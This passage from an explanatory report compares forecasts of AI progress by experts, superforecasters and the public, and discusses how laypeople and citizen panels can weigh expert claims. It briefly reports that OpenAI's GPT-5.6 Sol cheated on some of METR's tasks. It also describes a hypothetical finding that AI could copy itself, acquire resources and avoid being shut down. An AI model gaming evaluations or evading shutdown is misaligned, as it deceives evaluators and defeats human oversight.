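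Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.) The experts' better forecasts on AI made little difference to their overall score, partly because two badly wrong forecasts get similar Brier scores. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95 and one of 8.6% scores 0.84, although the second forecast is nearly four times as high.

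The college graduates who represented the public in the tournament scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a score that would rank around the third percentile of the tournament. The scores cover subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy, so they don't show how well the graduates judged AI in particular.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who gives a 4% chance to a disaster that never comes will score worse than a rule that gives it zero. The rules' success is therefore a poor reason to use them on every question. Predicting no change in AI's MATH scores, for example, would have been badly wrong.

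Forecasts made only a year ahead have been better. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares the median forecasts from a survey with AI's results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

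Even a year can be too far ahead to forecast accurately when progress is fast. *Hurtling through 2026* is an article in *Planned Obsolescence*, a newsletter about the future of AI, that reviews predictions from mid-January 2026. By early March, the prediction of how long a software task AI could complete already seemed clearly too cautious.

### LEAP's experts and public

The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published an accuracy report for LEAP yet, and most of the panel's questions are still open. The table compares some median forecasts with the best result published so far on each test.

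| Question | Public | Experts | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 50% | 75% | 50% (March 2026) |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 10% | 18% | 5.7% (August 2025) |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours (May 2026) |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | No confirmed result |

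The experts were closer than the public on FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the tiers of the test that LEAP asked about. That score reached the public's forecast for 2030 less than a year after the survey. OpenAI paid for the test and can see most of the solutions. The model scored 42% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see, but the difference may be due to chance.

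The experts' forecast will be the closer of the two if AI's best score by the end of 2030 is above 62.5%, halfway between the forecasts. The best score can only rise, and AI has since solved two Millennium problems, so this is very likely. The experts may even have been too cautious, since only 23% of them expected a score of 90% or more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records corrections to 123 of the roughly 290 problems in those tiers in June 2026, so scores on the new version are not strictly comparable with the forecasts.

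The result on work hours is less clear. LEAP showed respondents a starting figure of 2%, taken from an early version of a study by the economist Alexander Bick and co-authors. Murphy and colleagues later replaced it with 4.1% for November 2024, the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. The 2% figure may have led respondents to give lower forecasts. Bick and his co-authors put the share at 5.7% in August 2025. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it would pass the public's forecast of 10% in 2027 and reach about 16% in 2030, close to the experts' forecast of 18%. But two measurements are a weak basis for a five-year forecast, especially when the first is so uncertain.

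The software questions use a measure developed by METR. Its researchers pay skilled people to complete software tasks and record how long they take. They then test an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. Task length is the time a person takes, and AI agents usually finish several times faster.

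The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP put these questions to its panel on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, that was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and about 20 minutes short of the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts.

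The public's forecast of 3 hours is still the closest to the official record, but the evidence is too uncertain to say with confidence which group was most accurate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which examined METR's data file in October 2026, found no higher 80% figure, but METR had not published one for any newer leading model. METR tried to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some tasks. Depending on how METR counted the cheating, the task length at which the model succeeded half the time was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview, from 1.6 to 6.7 hours, also includes all three groups' forecasts.

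The groups differ much more on eight-hour tasks. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete these with 80% success by 2028, while the public's date was 2037. Metavert reports that METR's horizons have been doubling about every 129 days. At that rate, going from 3.1 to 8 hours would take about 1.4 doublings, or six months from the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. AI would then reach eight hours in autumn 2026, earlier than even the superforecasters expected. The public would be right only if the horizon doubled about once every eight years. The superforecasters were probably closest, but METR needs longer tasks and models that don't cheat before it can confirm this.

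In 2022, superforecasters expected much less of AI than experts did. By 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did, and their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. They may have learned from their mistakes in the XPT, although some of LEAP's superforecasters did not take part in it.

### Why a median beats most individuals

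All the LEAP figures above are medians, and a group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. Suppose five people guess a test score, and their guesses are 30, 40, 55, 70 and 90. The median is 55. If the true score is 60, the median is 5 points too low. The guesses of 30 and 40 are even lower, and the guesses of 70 and 90 are too high by 10 and 30 points. Whatever the true score is, the median will be at least as close to it as half the guesses are. A few people may beat the median on one question, but they will usually be different people on the next, so few individuals are as accurate as the median over many questions.

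In the XPT, the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

Combining forecasts cancels only the errors that people don't share. Suppose that every forecaster makes the same error b, and that each also makes an independent error of typical size σ. The expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is then

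b² + σ²/n

If people's guesses about a test score are typically off by 20 points for unrelated reasons, the average of 100 guesses will be off by only about 2 points. But suppose that reading the same outdated articles about AI also lowers everyone's guess by 20 points. A typical individual is then off by 28 points and the average of 100 people by 20.1. Adding a million more people who had read the same articles would only reduce the average's error to 20.0. A median behaves in much the same way.

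Forecasters of AI progress seem to have shared errors of this kind. For example, LEAP's experts, superforecasters and public were each too cautious about early success on the Millennium problems.

A question's wording can also push everyone's answers in the same direction. In 2023, Katja Grace and co-authors surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The survey's first edition, in 2016, had a similar gap of 77 years. These surveys are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a precise combined answer from thousands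 of experts can depend heavily on one word. Someone who saw only the answers about occupations would have thought researchers expected full automation to take most of a century.

Adding more forecasters can make a combined forecast worse if the new ones are poor. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament between AI forecasting programs and ten professional forecasters from Metaculus. A team of the ten best programs finished almost level with the professionals, 0.26 points per question behind, while a team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind.

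Medians also hide disagreement among experts. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and individual experts' uncertainty for the other 49%. For example, LEAP asked what share of sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of the experts said more than half, and another quarter said less than a tenth.

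### How the public does on ordinary questions

The public's record looks much better on questions about more familiar subjects. ForecastBench is a continuing test of how well people and AI systems forecast events such as whether inflation will exceed 3% next month or whether protests in Niger will increase. In 2024, its creators recruited 500 members of the public, mostly beginners at forecasting, through the research site Prolific and advertisements on Facebook. They also recruited 39 superforecasters. Both groups answered questions from the same set of 200. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, report these Brier scores for forecasts up to 180 days ahead, with lower scores being better:

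| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median superforecaster forecast | 0.096 |
| Median public forecast | 0.121 |
| Best AI model at the time | 0.122 |

The public came second, just ahead of the best AI model, which used existing crowd forecasts on some questions. The superforecasters' lead was too large to be chance, but part of it probably came from greater effort. They had nine days and could discuss the questions halfway through, while members of the public had an hour for 20 questions.

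This seems to conflict with the XPT, where the public did very badly. One reason may be that ForecastBench scored the median of about 49 public forecasts per question, while the XPT figure appears to describe individual members of the public. The median of many beginners' forecasts can be fairly accurate even if most of the individual forecasts are not.

The questions were also easier than questions about AI progress. Someone who knows how many protests Niger had in recent months can make a sensible forecast for next month. Unless something unusual happens, their error will be small, and other people's errors in the opposite direction will often offset it. Someone forecasting FrontierMath scores five years ahead has to judge how fast AI is improving, and people who rely on last year's chatbots will all tend to guess too low. The public's good result on ForecastBench and the superforecasters'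 better one are therefore weak evidence of how well either group can foresee AI progress.

AI systems have since caught up with the superforecasters on ForecastBench. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. In his 2026 column, Harford gives accuracy scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI system and 62.8 for the public (higher is better). A voter may soon be able to get an estimate of next month's inflation as good as a superforecaster's for almost no money. But these systems, like the superforecasters, have shown their accuracy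 on ordinary questions, so their estimates of AI progress deserve the same caution.

### Objections to the comparisons

Most of the questions that make the public look slow to recognise AI progress are about test scores, which don't measure AI's effects on society. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's working day. METR's tasks are mostly in software, come with clear instructions and have results that a computer can check. Someone who already knows the project can also do them faster. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

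Recent company data support this objection. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results predict. A member of the public who answered 2037 with an ordinary day's work in mind may therefore have been less wrong than she appears.

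She would still have been answering a different question, because LEAP asked about software tasks. The public also gave lower forecasts than the experts for work hours, which measure use directly. The evidence so far suggests that the public underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. There is much less evidence on whether the public has misjudged AI's effects on society, because few forecasts of those effects can be checked yet.

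None of these studies surveyed a fully representative sample of the public. Their participants were probably better forecasters than average, so the public as a whole might have done worse. Low effort could also have made LEAP's public participants look more sceptical about AI than they are. Murphy and colleagues tested this by comparing members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more AI progress, so low effort probably doesn't explain the gap between the public and the experts.

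The institute also had to correct one of LEAP's best-known results after criticism from titotal and others. It first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress, but the experts had forecast what share of the panel would choose each answer. This changes how their forecasts can be scored. If 60% of panellists choose "rapid" in 2030, an expert who predicted 23% was wrong by 37 percentage points. Treating her 23% as the probability of rapid progress, and counting rapid progress as having happened, would give her a Brier score of 0.59, although she never said how likely it was. The mistake does not affect the questions about FrontierMath, work hours or software tasks, where respondents forecast the measurements themselves.

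### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The XPT's organisers hoped that a good record on near-term questions would help identify whose views on distant risks to trust. The two main groups disagreed sharply about those risks. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Experts know the subject, while superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts. When announcing the results, the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute said both groups had "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future".

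Neither side was clearly more accurate on the 38 settled questions. The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on these questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Accuracy may still be relevant to judging long-run risk. With only 38 questions, some participants probably scored well by luck, which makes any real connection between skill and beliefs harder to see. Most of the questions also had little to do with what might cause a catastrophe. For example, correctly forecasting the price of hydrogen is weak evidence that someone understands how people might lose control of an AI system.

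A superforecaster can't dismiss AI risk by citing an excellent record on elections and wars. An AI expert who foresaw high MATH scores also can't claim that this proves her estimate of extinction risk, because she may have been right about how fast AI would improve and still be wrong about what people will do with it. The public can't claim authority from its record either, but a superforecaster's better score doesn't show that a voter with a different estimate of long-run risk is wrong.

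One of the XPT questions due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will be a better test of long-range judgement than MATH scores were, because participants had to forecast eight years ahead, though their forecasts for 2100 were for 78 years ahead.

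## How non-specialists can weigh experts, and what citizen panels add

A voter who wants to know whether AI could wipe out humanity will find famous scientists on both sides. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Hinton and Bengio signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while LeCun has dismissed such fears. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about human extinction, and the voter can't follow the technical arguments well enough to decide for herself.

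### Five kinds of evidence about experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could have good reason to believe one expert over another without becoming an expert herself. In *Experts* (2001), he listed five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical claims are true, but can watch how the expert handles objections. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who answers none, though Goldman warns that a skilled debater can look better informed than he is. Voters can use this method on AI because it doesn't require a historical precedent. But it won't help them much, because both sides of the AI debate have been arguing for years and have replies ready for all the well-known objections.

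Agreement among experts is worth less than it seems if they copy one another. Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then hears it from an expert who is right 70% of the time. She should now give it a 70% chance. If a second, equally reliable expert reached the same view independently, she should raise that to 84%. If he simply repeats whatever the first expert says, she should stay at 70%, and a hundred more followers wouldn't change that. In Goldman's analysis, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if

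P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions never add anything. For example, if a follower compared several leaders before choosing one, that choice gives a novice some evidence about the leader. Many AI researchers read the same papers and work with the same few companies, so the hundreds of signatures on the 2023 statement are much weaker evidence than hundreds of independent judgements would be. They still show that more than a few eccentrics share the worry.

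A voter can't use credentials to choose between three winners of the same prize. They won it for making neural networks work, and that achievement is weak evidence that any of them can foresee what governments and criminals will do with AI.

Information about experts' interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The leaders of the biggest AI companies, who need to attract investors, have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of LEAP's experts expected it later, according to Murphy and colleagues. That is a reason to discount the leaders' forecasts but not to ignore them, since Demis Hassabis's forecast about the Millennium problems was only about two months off. A company's interests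 are harder to judge when it warns that its own product is dangerous, because the warning could drive customers away or advertise how powerful the product is.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but she can see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. After several correct predictions, she has good reason to trust the next one. Some long-range political forecasts are now old enough to check in the same way. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small, and the researchers had chosen subjects that change slowly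 and have known causes.

AI experts have track records on test scores and similar questions, though only for a few years. These records can help a novice decide whom to believe about next year's models, but none exist for human extinction. On unprecedented questions, the novice has to rely mainly on how experts answer objections, what they stand to gain, and whether those who agree reached their views separately. The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that even judging the experts instead of the issue won't reliably give a novice a better justified opinion.

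### Anderson's test, and what to do without a consensus

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) is more confident in the public. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that anyone with a high school education and web access can judge whom to trust on a scientific question. She ranks expertise in eight levels, from laypeople to the leaders of the relevant field. She then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or quotations taken out of context, and signs that a person evades criticism.

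One of her examples is a man who claims that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series of whale ancestors whose hind legs shrink and whose nostrils move to the top of the head. The man repeats his claim. An onlooker who knows nothing about whales can still see that he hasn't answered.

Anderson's final step is to check whether the trustworthy experts agree. She shows that this is easy for climate change. A quick search finds a survey of scientific papers in which 75% accepted that humans are warming the planet, 25% took no position and none rejected it. Where experts haven't yet reached a consensus, she advises laypeople to suspend judgement.

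That advice is the main obstacle to using her test on AI. When LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. A voter can suspend judgement about who is right, but a government that delays a law until the experts agree has still made a choice. Anderson's ranking is also harder to apply because predicting AI's effects draws on several fields, including computer science, economics and politics. This may matter less than it seems, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

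Her test is still useful for narrower claims. The median expert in LEAP was 75% sure that generative AI would assist with at least 9% of American working hours in 2030, more than four times the starting figure the panel had seen. A politician who says AI will hardly spread beyond its present users therefore contradicts most experts, even though those experts disagree about how far it will spread. Her tests of honesty and openness to criticism don't require a consensus.

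### Disagreement between experts and doubt within each

Only about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts (51%) came from differences between experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, so finding out which expert is right would solve only part of the problem.

Suppose one expert expects AI to score 40 on a test and another expects 80, and each thinks her guess could easily be off by 20 points. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The variance within each expert's forecast is 20² = 400. Each guess is also 20 points from their mean of 60, so the variance between the experts is 20² = 400. The total is 800, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement, much as in LEAP.

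The combined forecast has a typical error of about 28 points, the square root of 800. If the voter learned for certain which expert had the better view, that error would fall to 20 points, a reduction of less than a third.

A panel can also look united when its members are all very unsure. If both experts had said "60, give or take 28", they would have agreed completely but known no more than before. People who read only the experts' best guesses can't tell these situations apart, so reports of expert forecasts should give the experts' ranges as well.

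### Combining 2% and 40%

Now suppose that one expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe and another gives 40%, and the voter has no reason to trust either more. The simplest method is to take the arithmetic mean:

(2% + 40%) / 2 = 21%

This is the right answer if she thinks that one of the two has the correct probability and that each is equally likely to be right.

Another method averages the odds. A probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, or 0.0204, and 40% means odds of 2 to 3, or 0.667. The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

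√(0.0204 × 0.667) = 0.117

Odds of 0.117 equal a probability of about 10%, half the first answer. In this method, a move from 2% to 4% counts about as much as a move from 25% to 40%, because both roughly double the odds.

The geometric method is more consistent when new evidence arrives. Suppose both experts learn of a result that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is if none is coming. They should raise their forecasts to about 8% and 73%. With the geometric method, the voter gets 32% whether she combines the forecasts before or after this update. With the arithmetic mean, she gets 52% if she combines them before it and 40% if she combines them after.

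Its weakness is that it is very sensitive to tiny probabilities.

| The two forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 30% | 29% |
| 2% and 40% | 21% | 10% |
| 0.01% and 40% | 20% | 0.8% |

The choice of method hardly matters when the experts' forecasts are close. But if the lower forecast falls from 2% to 0.01%, the geometric mean falls from 10% to under 1%, and a single forecast of zero would make it zero whatever the other experts say. Few people can reliably tell a risk of 2% from one of 0.01%. A voter who suspects that the low forecaster just means "very unlikely" has a good reason to prefer the arithmetic mean, or at least to calculate both.

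Neither average is right if the experts know different things. Suppose two doctors each run a different test on a patient who has a 10% chance of having a disease. Each gets a result that is six times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, so each separately concludes that the chance of disease is 40%. Any average of their estimates is also 40%. But if the tests are independent, someone who knows both results should multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 36 (6 × 6), which gives 4 to 1, or 80%.

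Tetlock and colleagues make the same distinction. Simple averaging is enough when forecasters share the same information and make random mistakes with it, but more complex methods do better when each forecaster knows something the others don't. AI experts mostly have access to the same published research, so cases like the doctors' are probably unusual among them. An exception would be an employee who has tested a model her company hasn't released.

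### What happened when the two sides debated

The voter wouldn't need to average the experts' estimates if the experts could agree. The XPT's experts and superforecasters had several months to try, but their estimates remained far apart. According to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with one of the organisers, experts gave a 6% chance that humans would go extinct from any cause by 2100, and superforecasters gave 1%. Their estimates were proportionally closer for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, at 20% and 9%.

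Critics suggested that participants hadn't engaged seriously with each other's arguments. To test this, the organisers brought together 22 people who disagreed even more strongly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed and what evidence would change their minds. Eleven were specialists worried about AI, and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, wrote and talked for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

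At the start of the project, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants who changed their forecasts said the project's arguments weren't the reason.

Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only a 1% chance, so on average they expected the answer to move their estimate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The typical pair of opponents were 22.7 points apart, and one of the strongest questions would be expected to close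 that gap by about 1.2 points. Some popular topics, such as AI's effects on the economy over the next few years, seemed to matter little to either side.

Despite their different headline numbers, the two sides had similar long-run expectations. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of disaster within the next thousand years, counting outcomes such as a collapse in human well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. They disagreed mostly about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

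They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal for other species. A voter can consider which starting point is better without technical training. She can also sort each side's premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals, as *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk, does. If two experts define "catastrophe" differently, she may not have to choose between them.

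The organisers concluded that misunderstanding was not the main problem, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A commenter on their announcement partly disagreed, pointing out that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's leading argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The project also selected people for their extreme disagreement, and AI has improved greatly since 2023. Its results are good evidence that time and goodwill don't guarantee agreement, but not that less committed experts would be just as hard to persuade.

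### What happens when citizens get time and briefings

Ordinary citizens usually have less at stake in either side, and several organisations have asked them what they think about AI after they have studied it. In a deliberative poll, a random sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and answers the questionnaire again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, meets for longer and writes recommendations.

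In October 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on proposals from Colorado's law on AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part. Another 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans formed control groups.

The control groups matter because opinions can change for reasons other than deliberation. Suppose support for a law rises from 40% to 52% among participants. If it also rises from 40% to 47% in the control group, perhaps because of a scandal in the news, only 5 of the 12 points are due to the deliberation. An earlier Stanford poll, on chatbots, had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in its control groups (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum Results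 Analysis*, 2024).

In November 2025 the Stanford lab held a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them for medical or financial ones. During the discussions, they became open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before it completes an action. A poll that asked only whether people want AI to handle their money would not have shown that safeguards affected their answer.

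Governments have begun to organise panels too. The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia invited 5,000 residents aged 16 and over to join an assembly on AI in public services, and 376 applied. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* reports that 78 of them, chosen to match the population on age, gender, origin, education and size of community, met on eight days between April and June 2026. All members of the state parliament can join a debate on the assembly's proposals, according to Bürgerrat's *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*. Mehr Demokratie also describes an assembly in Snohomish County, near Seattle, where 29 residents spent about 40 hours over three weekends writing recommendations on how the county should use AI. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 randomly selected citizens wrote 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and human control,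 according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*.

Such groups differ from the public, partly because their members volunteer. In North Rhine-Westphalia, 92.5% of the people invited didn't apply. The organisers could correct for a shortage of young applicants, but not for an excess of people interested enough in AI to give up eight days. Groups also differ from the public by chance. If half the population supports a proposal, support in a random group of 40 will often be anywhere from 35% to 65%. A vote of 24 to 16 is therefore weak evidence of what the whole country would think after the same briefing.

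The published results mostly concern what people want, and none of these projects appears to have tested whether members became better at predicting what AI will do. Some check what participants learned. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on knowledge gains at a forum on AI wearables, such as smart glasses, that it organised with Meta in November 2025, and compares participants with a control group. But a person can remember everything in a briefing and still badly misjudge how fast AI will improve. An organiser could cheaply test whether participants' predictions improve by asking them and a control group, before and after the forum, for forecasts that will be settled within a year.

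### Who writes the briefing

People who know little about a subject depend heavily on whoever introduces them to it. At Nate Soares's talk at Harvard, newcomers to AI risk raised their estimates the most. Kestin and Soares also found that newcomers and experts had held similar views beforehand, so the gap between them afterwards came from the event. Newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than twice the audience average. They had heard a 13-minute talk and about 50 minutes of conversation and questions. The results don't show that their new estimates were better.

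Deliberative polls try to avoid this problem by having people with different views check the materials. For the forum on AI agents, academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefings for balance and accuracy, and some of them also answered participants' questions. In the chatbot poll, participants put their questions to panels of competing experts, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

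A panel can get balanced answers and still have a slanted agenda. Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere collaborated on the forum on agents, and all of them had an interest in the subject. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that the forum set out to learn how people should use agents and which uses they find most valuable. Both questions assume that people will use agents. Someone who thinks companies should stop building them could take part for days without hearing a question that fits her view. A campaign group that opened with "How can we stop dangerous AI agents?" would tilt the discussion the other way.

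Organisers could measure their own influence by giving randomly chosen groups different briefings, each written by a different side. If the groups ended up with similar views, people would have more reason to trust the result. Organisers can't isolate the briefing's effect using the control groups in these polls, which only show the effect of the whole event.

### Whether many citizens judge better than a few experts

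In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved a result that seems to favour the public. Suppose voters choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each voter has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others. If p is 60%, the chance that the majority of three voters is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

The advantage grows with the number of voters. If each voter has only a 55% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and in a group of 1,001 about 99.9%.

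The theorem also implies that if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter has a 45% chance of being right, a majority vote of 101 people is right only 16% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 almost never is. This may apply to questions about AI's progress. The public in LEAP gave a median forecast of 50% for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030. If they had voted on whether AI would pass 60%, most would have said no, and they would very probably have been wrong. A larger electorate would have made that wrong answer more likely. Voters who get their information from the same sources also aren't independent, so a thousand of them may be worth only a few dozen independent voters.

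The political theorist Hélène Landemore made a broader case for the many in her book *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that a large and varied group can outperform a small group of experts who think alike, because its members notice different things, and she has recommended choosing decision-makers by lot. Part of the argument rests on an exact relationship between a group's error and its members' errors:

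squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

If the true score is 70, the two experts who guessed 40 and 80 have squared errors of 900 and 100, which average 500. The variance of their guesses is 400. The squared error of their average guess, 60, is the average squared error minus the variance, or 500 − 400 = 100. For a given level of individual error, more varied guesses make the group's average more accurate. But adding people whose guesses differ because they are badly wrong also raises the average individual error, which can cancel the benefit.

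Panel members with varied backgrounds should therefore help most where they know something that specialists don't. Anderson also notes that laypeople's experience often bears on scientific questions. A nurse knows which parts of her shift a chatbot could take over, and a lorry driver knows what work remains at the loading dock after the motorway drive. Their knowledge is relevant to how quickly employers will adopt AI, but it won't help them predict an AI's score on a mathematics test.

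The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks voters' mistakes mostly don't cancel out. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that people have little reason to study politics, since one vote almost never changes an election, and that their ignorance pushes many of them towards the same errors. He compares voters to a jury that convicts a man without listening to the evidence. He argues that people have a right not to be governed that way, and that countries should consider giving more power, such as extra votes, to citizens who can show they are well informed.

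Citizen panels answer part of Brennan's complaint. A member of a 78-person assembly has far more influence than one voter among millions, so she has a better reason to read the briefing. But a panel can't remove errors that its experts and briefings share. Brennan's remedy would be hard to apply to AI, because someone would have to decide what counts as well informed. A test of how chatbots work would exclude most of the public. OpenAI's researchers would have passed it easily, yet they were still surprised by their own system's Navier–Stokes proof.

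Knowledgeable people may also have different interests from the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 people who work on AI and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. It found that 31% of the practitioners thought companies should be able to train AI on copyrighted work without the owners' consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a possible conflict of interest, since many practitioners have well-paid careers that benefit from easy access to data. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media and university mailing lists, but the gap is very large. How much control a novelist should have over her work is not a technical question, so giving the practitioners extra votes would shift policy towards their interests without making it better informed.

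Condorcet's theorem and accuracy scores don't apply to that question either, since both assume that one of the answers is correct. The people deciding need to be a fair sample of those affected and to understand the options. Citizen panels are better suited to such questions than to forecasting.

Most real decisions need judgements about both values and facts. Suppose a panel has to decide whether an AI agent should ask its user before every payment. Members can say how much inconvenience they would accept to avoid losing £500, and an engineer's opinion on that deserves no extra weight. But they can't work out by discussion how often the agent pays the wrong person. If their briefing puts the rate at one in 10,000 payments when it is really one in 100, they could deliberate well and still choose a rule they would reject if they knew the true rate.

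## Deciding and communicating when the trajectory is uncertain

A panel that sets a rule for AI payments can change it once the error rate becomes clear. A government planning for the next ten years of AI has a harder problem, because nobody can predict how fast AI will improve. The government also has to explain its choice to voters who may want a more definite forecast than anyone can give.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

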